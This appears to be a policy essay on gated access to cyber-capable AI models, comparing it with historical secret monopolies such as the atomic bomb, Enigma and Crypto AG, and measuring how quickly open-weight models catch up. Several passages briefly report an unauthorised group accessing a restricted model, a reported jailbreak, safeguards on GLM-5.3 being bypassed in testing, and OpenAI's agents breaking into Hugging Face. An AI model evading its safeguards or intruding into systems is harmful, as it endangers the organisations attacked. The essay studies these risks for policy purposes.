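The NSA was among the first 50 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Other US agencies had to negotiate for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of the model, even as officials tried to blacklist the company over its feud with the Pentagon. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) pointed to a White House move to let agencies use it.

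Outside the United States, the programme's expansion in June gave access to Mythos Preview to NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them again in June. Both bodies examine models to judge how dangerous they are, which is a more limited role than using them in daily work.

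The NSA has the most to gain from early access. It protects sensitive American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws helps with both. Under the June order, an agency's early access comes with conditions on use, confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property, but Trump did not specify them. If developers and agencies agree on loose terms, 30 days of early access could be long enough for the NSA to search a foreign government's software for flaws before the software's makers could run the same model.

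Parts of the order would widen access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government was also to set up a clearinghouse that companies could join voluntarily, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. If that works, organisations that never qualify for a model could still receive the fixes.

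### Arguments for and against gating

Supporters of gating argue that it gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Members of the programme could use that time to repair software that millions of other people depend on. In this respect gated access differs from a company keeping a model for its own profit, because the repairs benefit people who never use the model.

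Other developers may match Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic hoped. On 26 June, 80 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, and one benchmark is not enough to show whether the two models are equally dangerous. OpenAI also found that Sol was better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and released it with safeguards. The next developer to reach that level might be less careful.

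A head start helps defenders only if they can use the time to repair flaws. Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the slow part of security work. People still have to verify each report, tell the software's maintainers and distribute a fix, and many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. If they fall behind, a longer head start only adds to the list of known but unrepaired flaws. Anthropic has therefore shifted some of its support to repair work. In August it set up a fund of $35 million in free use of Claude to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities.

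Repairs can create risk, because a public fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public. If everyone had such a model, organisations that take weeks to install updates would be badly exposed. This strengthens the case for restricting access as long as the restriction holds, but it may not hold perfectly. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch.

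Critics object that gating lets two private companies and one government decide whom to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering a stock-market listing in June, and Axios observed that selective access allowed them to both restrict a dangerous capability and make money from it. A company's staff could easily favour a large customer over a small hospital without admitting it, even to themselves. Supporters can reply that somebody has to choose, because releasing the unrestricted model to everyone would also give it to criminals. The requirements published in October are also an improvement on lobbying, since applicants at least know what they have to prove.

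The government's part in these decisions is harder to defend, given what happened in June. Its directive to Anthropic did not specify the danger, so the company had to infer the reason from a report it believed was the source. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox. The June order had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days before the directive, yet officials used export controls to stop a public release.

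A supporter of the government could answer that officials learned of a possible jailbreak three days after a powerful model went on sale, and that a 19-day pause does little harm compared with a serious attack. Officials also reversed the decision once they had tested the new safeguards. But the pause affected every customer, although the evidence concerned one narrow technique, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new model from every developer. OpenAI made a related complaint when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, writing that such government access processes should not become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users.

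The companies do not want to make all these decisions themselves. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. In June, it said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. Under its terms in early December, Anthropic still decided who could join its programme and could withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it saw activity that broke its policies.

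## How long secret technological monopolies have lasted

Gated access and internal deployment give a developer an advantage only until a rival builds an equivalent. Governments tried to keep technologies to themselves long before AI companies did, and six of their attempts are now well documented. In those six cases, the exclusive period lasted from nine months to almost half a century.

One explanation for this range is that using some technologies reveals them to rivals. An atomic explosion proves that a bomb is possible and scatters debris that other states can analyse, so they start copying it or speed up work they had already begun. Codebreaking works only while the victim does not know about it, so the codebreaker has a strong reason to hide the method, and using it leaves rivals little to study. If this explanation is right, monopolies should last longer when the technology can be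 used without revealing it.

In the table, the exclusive period runs from when the holder first had the capability until someone else matched it or the holder no longer had a use for it. The public often didn't learn of the capability until long after that period ended.

| Case | Start | End | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union tested its own bomb |
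| US hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months | The Soviet Union tested a bomb of a different design |
| British reading of Enigma | Spring 1940 | May 1945 | 5 years, with gaps | Germany surrendered; the public learned of it in the 1970s |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | January 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | American academics invented it independently; GCHQ disclosed its own work in 1997 |
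| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Academics rediscovered and published it |
| CIA ownership of the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG | June 1970 | 2018 | 48 years | The CIA sold the company's assets; journalists exposed the operation in 2020 |

### The atomic bomb

The physics of nuclear fission was public before the Second World War began, and physicists in several countries discussed chain reactions in print. The United States kept its bomb programme secret until August 1945. After that it still hid the design of the bombs, much of the method for making their explosive material, and how many it had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his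 complaint that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed other countries the most useful fact, that an atomic bomb works. Within a week, the US government published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the project had produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Stalin already knew about the programme from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately gave Soviet intelligence information about the plutonium bomb. Soviet engineers closely followed that bomb's design for their first weapon.

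Espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, according to William Burr (2009), who edited a National Security Archive collection of declassified records on the 1949 Soviet test. On that estimate, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1951 without spies.

Spies could supply a bomb design but not plutonium, so the Soviet programme had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium itself. Its first experimental reactor was running by December 1946. Factories in the Soviet zone of Germany made the distilled calcium it needed to obtain uranium metal from ore. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) adds records on the German scientists who helped. The need to produce nuclear material is the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks, yet it delayed a determined state by only four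 years.

American intelligence expected the lead to last about twice as long as it did. In 1948 and 1949 CIA analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet test, and they repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. CIA field officers had collected detailed information about the calcium, but the analysts had not considered it. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, told Congress that the error was only a few months, since the estimates had also called mid-1950 possible. Senator Eugene Milliken called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

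The Soviet government tried to hide its successful test because it did not want to give the United States a reason to build weapons faster. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters. The US detection network's 111 previous alerts had all had natural causes. After more flights and laboratory analysis, scientists agreed that the dust came from a plutonium bomb, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. According to History News Network, the announcement shocked Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect such a test.

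### What the atomic monopoly was worth

For more than half of its atomic monopoly, the United States had about a dozen bombs at most to threaten anyone with, and specialist teams had to assemble each one before use. The stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy (1993). In May 1949 a US military committee concluded that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

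Stalin was willing to confront the United States while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1948 he closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet atomic test.

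Historians disagree about how much the bomb mattered in Berlin. It did not prevent the blockade, and a threat to destroy Soviet cities over access to a road would have been hard to believe. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, perhaps partly because they feared war with an atomic power. Stalin's behaviour after the monopoly ended suggests that it had restrained him. Burr writes that the Soviet test emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Communist victory in China in 1949 probably encouraged him too, so the bomb's effect is hard to isolate.

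Stalin's confidence had changed much more than the military balance. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable ones at the end of that year and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The United States therefore kept a large numerical advantage for years after losing its monopoly. But it had built most of its 1949 stockpile in the monopoly's final year, so it had little time to use those bombs while no other country could respond with its own.

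The hydrogen bomb gave the United States an even shorter lead. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the first Soviet thermonuclear test "a scant nine months" after the first American one. The lead was three years if measured to November 1955, when Soviet scientists first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one. Their 1953 bomb used a simpler design and got only part of its energy from fusion, but it was small enough to drop from a plane, while the American device of 1952 was the size of a building and no aircraft could carry it.

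### Reading Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with rotating wheels that changed the encryption after every letter. The machine was publicly known because a German company had sold a commercial version in the 1920s, but Germany's enemies kept secret their ability to read messages encrypted with the military version.

Poland, France and Britain broke Germany's Enigma cipher through both espionage and mathematics. In 1931 Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an official in the German cipher office, began selling documents about the Enigma machine to French intelligence, and the French officer Gustave Bertrand passed them to Poland. Using these documents, the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the machine's internal wiring in late 1932. Polish codebreakers read German messages for several years, and in July 1939 they showed British and French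 colleagues their methods. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed faster machines to search for each day's settings. The Royal Navy also captured documents from German ships.

The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of wartime intelligence, explains its slow start in his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Bletchley regularly read some Enigma messages from the spring of 1940, but Ultra made no real contribution until the spring of 1941 because the armed forces lacked experience in using the intelligence and secure ways to pass it on.

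Codebreakers could also lose access. Bletchley broke the naval Enigma in June 1941, but when U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using a new key that Bletchley could not read until December. Allied shipping losses rose sharply in the meantime. Germany read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, which helped Rommel's army in North Africa.

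Thousands of people worked at Bletchley, and most saw only a small part of the operation. One of them, John Cairncross, was a Soviet agent and passed decoded messages to Moscow. The Allies kept their advantage because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had no reason to warn it. A secret of this kind can survive a leak that does not reach the people who could change their codes.

Keeping Ultra secret limited how the Allies could use it. Before attacking a convoy they had found through Ultra, the British often sent a plane over it so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. An attack without a plausible cover story could have exposed Ultra, which was worth far more to the Allies than sinking the ships.

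The British government kept Ultra secret for almost thirty years after the war. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, credits Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham, a former British intelligence officer, with revealing it in the 1970s. Until then, Hinsley notes, the standard histories of campaigns that Ultra had influenced did not mention it.

### How much Ultra shortened the war

The clearest evidence that Ultra mattered comes from the Atlantic. From March to June 1941, U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December, when Bletchley could read naval messages and the navy could route convoys away from the U-boats, they sank an average of 120,000 tons a month. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats.

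Estimating how much Ultra shortened the war requires a guess about how the war would have gone without it. Hinsley argues that Ultra alone stopped Rommel from taking Egypt in the summer of 1942, and that losing Egypt would have delayed the conquest of North Africa by at least a year. U-boats would also have sunk more ships for longer. He thinks it reasonable to believe that the Allies would have had to put off the invasion of France from 1944 to 1946. He rejects the claim that Ultra won the war, because Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it and the Soviet Union survived the first German attacks with none, as far as he knew.

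Estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war vary. The BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports that an official history put the figure at two to four years and described the war's outcome as uncertain without Ultra. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives Hinsley's personal view as certainly one year and perhaps two. John Ferris, who wrote a 2020 authorised history of GCHQ, told the BBC that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some people have claimed. He points out that Germany was ahead in codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure.

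Hinsley's own account also contains evidence that Ultra had a smaller effect. British commanders knew the full German plan for the attack on Crete in 1941 and still lost the island. At Alamein in 1942, Ultra mattered less than a British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. The longest estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war also depend on what the Allies would have done with the atomic bomb, which was ready in the summer of 1945 and could have ended a longer war in Europe. Hinsley raises this question and says no historian can answer it.

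### Two discoveries that academics made again

Two people who want to exchange secret messages normally have to share a key beforehand, which had been a problem for armies for centuries. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another that decrypts it. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, proved in January 1970 that this was possible in theory. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, in which the recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes only the product. To read the messages, an eavesdropper has to find the original primes, which is extremely slow for large numbers.

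GCHQ kept this secret, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in the United States published the general idea in 1976. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a method that Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, considers essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ's lead lasted about six years for the idea and three and a half for the practical method. Its researchers missed one class of methods that academics developed in the 1970s. The agency disclosed its work in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Ellis had a stake in his account, but Diffie, who had the most credit to lose, accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education.

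GCHQ gained little from those years. Bruce Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that it had found the mathematics without seeing what it was for. Soldiers mostly exchange messages within a fixed chain of command, which can distribute keys. Public-key methods are most valuable to strangers who have never had a chance to share a key, such as a shop and its customers, and secrecy kept the idea from them. GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

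Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, stayed hidden for longer. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. DES mixes a message with a secret key over 16 rounds, which makes a single message hard to trace. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker instead compares two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes both with the same key, so the key cancels out in the comparison. Some differences going into a round are especially likely to produce particular differences coming out, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can work out the key.

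The designers arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. Don Coppersmith, who was on the IBM team, calculates in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the attack would need more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes (a million gigabytes) of text encrypted by the victim's own machine. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, because it had concluded after discussions with the NSA that publishing them would reveal the method and weaken the American advantage in cryptography.

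Academics discovered differential cryptanalysis independently. Some of the ideas appeared in a 1988 attack on a Japanese cipher, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method the same year, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Coppersmith, who helped design DES, has an obvious interest in defending it, and he acknowledges this. But the DES tables have been public since the 1970s, so anyone can test them, and the attack performs poorly against them, as it should if the designers knew about it. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir also report that Coppersmith told them IBM had known of the method earlier.

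It is unclear what the United States gained by keeping the method secret for about 16 years. The NSA could have used it against many foreign ciphers, but has not published what it read. Secrecy also had a drawback, because many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES.

These two cases complicate the contrast between visible and hidden advantages, because GCHQ kept its discovery secret and still lost its practical lead sooner than the United States lost its atomic one. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a method but not from working on the same problem. The same risk applies to secret trading methods, hoarded software flaws and withheld AI models.

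### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 it was secretly owned by the CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, draws on both agencies' internal histories. Their ownership grew out of a 1951 agreement in which the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, promised to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. By 1967 the NSA was designing the machines' inner workings.

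The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. A weakened machine's output looked random, but its pattern repeated often enough for NSA computers to find it, which could cut months of work to seconds. At times, including in the 1980s, the machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the 1982 Falklands War, the United States passed intelligence about Argentina's military to Britain. Ferris told the BBC that he doubts Britain could have won the war without GCHQ's ability to read Argentine messages.

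The United States learned much less this way about its main adversaries. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought its machines, although the CIA picked up some information from other countries' dealings with them. This kind of hidden advantage works best against people who trust the supplier, and many of those who trusted this company were American allies. The BND was often shocked by the CIA's willingness to spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

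Many people knew some part of the secret. Other European intelligence services were told or worked it out, and the Swiss service eventually learned of it and benefited from the eavesdropping. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, remained uninformed for a long time. Only one member of the company's new board in 1970 knew about the CIA's role. Papers released in the 1970s, careless remarks by President Reagan and Iran's arrest of a Crypto salesman in 1992 raised suspicions. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA bought its share and continued until 2018.

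A rival laboratory can discover a cipher or a bomb through its own research, but it cannot discover who controls a company that way. Outsiders needed a leak or a careful examination of the machines, and most customers had no reason to look. The spread of strong encryption online eventually damaged the operation more than any of the leaks, because fewer governments needed Crypto's machines. Public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had kept secret, underlies most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

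### Secrets missing from the table

All the hidden cases in this table became public after 1970. A historian who compiled it that year could have included only the two bombs, and would have concluded that secret monopolies last less than five years. Ellis explains that agencies usually disclose a cryptographic secret only once they are satisfied that keeping it would bring no further benefit, so a method that still works is unlikely to appear on any list. The table therefore probably understates how long the most successful hidden advantages last.

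Governments also withhold information about former secrets. In 2008 the CIA refused to release much of its material on the 1949 Soviet test, and the Truman Library has withdrawn once-public documents on the subject. GCHQ gave Ferris wide access for his history but restricted what he could write about some codebreaking techniques. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reports that the agency declassified two more of Ellis's papers that year, almost two decades after it first told his story.

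Short-lived secrets can also be missing from the record, because an agency that invents a method and reads about it in a journal a year later has little reason to tell anyone. Schneier notes that the NSA has sometimes claimed to have had public-key cryptography before it heard of the British work, and that outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. Nobody can calculate how long a secret usually lasts without knowing how many failed quickly. The known cases show only that a hidden advantage can last for decades.

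The longest case became fully public only because someone gave the CIA's internal history to journalists. Without that source, the longest exclusive period in the table would be about 16 years.

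## How quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up

Researchers can time the spread of AI capabilities by running every released model through the same tests. They usually measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models, which customers can use but not download. In most measurements from 2026, this lag was between two and eight months. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, no company can reserve that ability for chosen users.

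### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to count the days from the first closed model with a given score to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Raschka (2026) gives a recent example in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

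Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and seven points. Scores for individual models are rough. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, about 152 points, with a margin of error from 148 to 159, a range wider than the gap between open and closed models.

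*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, measures only hacking ability. It tests two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in two ways. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a person with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where it had to complete up to 32 steps in order. A human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack.

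In UK AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

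UK AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four released closed models had already completed it.

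### Why the figures disagree

Testers can estimate quite different lags for the same model. In the table, CAISI (2026) supplies two figures for GLM-5.2, and its figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The shortest lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), who used the main Artificial Analysis index.

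| Open-weight model | Tester | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | General | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
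| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary even more for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, which would mean no lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 made 50 successful attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch's figure probably deserves the most weight, because Z.ai was advertising its own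 model and Anthropic has long argued that open weights are dangerous.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The public ones underestimated open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developer would.

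It is even harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the apparent progress came from coding. On that date, Raschka's measurement still put the best open-weight model three months behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover several years, because people design each one around what models of that time could nearly do.

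A lag in months also understates how much better the newest closed model can be. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the main Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### From public lag to lead time

All these lags start on the day a closed model became public. The lead time starts earlier, when the developer's own staff can first use the model. Suppose a company begins using a model internally on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 August. The public lag is four months, which is Epoch's average, but the lead time is seven:

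lead time = months of internal use before release + public lag

Three months of internal use is realistic, since by late November OpenAI had been using its unreleased mathematics model for about that long.

The open-weight developer in this example may also have kept its model private for a while. If it had the model running by 1 July, the first company's lead over it was only six months, although everyone else still had to wait seven months for the weights.

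The measured lag can fall without rivals getting faster. If the company had waited until 1 June to release its model, and the open-weight model had still arrived on 1 August, the measured lag would have dropped to two months, but the lead time would have been the same. Delayed releases could partly explain the narrowing gap that UK AISI reports, but outsiders cannot check because developers rarely publish when internal use began. Gated models cause a similar problem. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview.

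Closed rivals usually catch up sooner than open-weight developers. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model, and the two scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index. Google reached that level two weeks later and Meta in early April. OpenAI reported that it took 80 days to match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A company's lead therefore often lasts weeks against its main competitors, compared with months against open-weight models.

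### How rivals catch up

Rivals catch up in six main ways, and withholding a model completely blocks only distillation.

Published research helps anyone with enough chips catch up, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's core techniques are well known rests largely on that research. A developer can withhold a model and still publish the method behind it, or sell a model without explaining how it was made. In practice, a company that withholds a model will probably withhold the method too.

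Staff who change employers take what they know with them, even if the company withholds its model from the public. Withholding it may make that knowledge more valuable, because competitors cannot learn the same things by using the model. A company can tell fewer employees how the model works, but then fewer of them can improve it.

A rival that depends on distillation falls further behind each month that a model stays in internal use. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said that unauthorised distillation produces models that look comparable on some benchmarks but do not match the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. Kimi K3's results fit the memo better, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible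 explanation. Distilled models may lag at hacking because American companies' public models refuse many requests to write attacks, which leaves little to copy. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

Someone could still steal a model that its developer withholds, although it may be stored on fewer computers than one that is for sale. The lag figures would not reflect a theft unless the thief published the model.

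Cheaper training lets a poorer rival reach the same level later. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5.2 and got every gain from post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. A shortage of chips hinders this kind of catching up, but withholding a model does not. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result. If stronger defences against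 distillation also slow Chinese developers, the article forecasts that their lag will grow from between three and six months to as much as nine.

Rivals can rediscover a capability without any contact with the first developer. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes that model's success to Z.ai being very good at its work and having built this line of models since 2021. The near-simultaneous releases by four American companies also suggest that they were solving the same problems at the same time. A developer can slow rivals a little by also keeping its model's results secret.

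### Whether a lead of months is long enough

Much of what people want from AI takes longer than seven months to get. Even Ultra took about a year to become useful, and a company that wanted to reorganise hospitals or banks around a better model would probably lose its lead before it finished. Buyers may also not pay much for a small lead. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* explains that the research firm RedMonk thinks buyers care about whether a model is good enough for the job, and that open-weight models passed that threshold between April and July 2026.

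Other uses take days or weeks. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem. Project Glasswing's members found their first 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, long before the release of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares that model to Mythos Preview in its ability to build attacks. An intelligence service with sole access could use the same weeks to copy a foreign government's files, which it would keep after its lead ended. UK AISI describes the lag as a short time in which defenders can prepare.

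The leader may also have a better model by the time a rival matches its old one. If the lead stays at seven months, rivals always have roughly what the leader had seven months earlier, so the leader never competes on equal terms even though each particular advantage expires. The lead might also grow if AI speeds up AI research.

### Whether open-weight developers will keep publishing their best models

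Open-weight models limit what a developer can gain by withholding its models, because everyone else can use them instead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked closed frontier models for help. According to @IT, they refused because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

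Relying on open-weight models as a fallback has safety drawbacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The fallback also mainly helps people with a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware take up to a year to match the frontier.

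Developers were still publishing strong models at the end of 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon released Ergo in December. RedMonk counted 51 percent of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form. In late July, the White House threatened to ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with a public letter against restricting open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Many of the signatories make money from open models without selling the models themselves. Nvidia sells the chips, and Alibaba and Google use their models to bring in cloud customers.

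Several developers have become more restrictive about releasing their models. Meta, which once published the weights of its Llama models, moved to the closed Muse Spark in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under stricter licence terms than Kimi K2. Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but limited commercial use of the large one. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By late September, anyone could download it.

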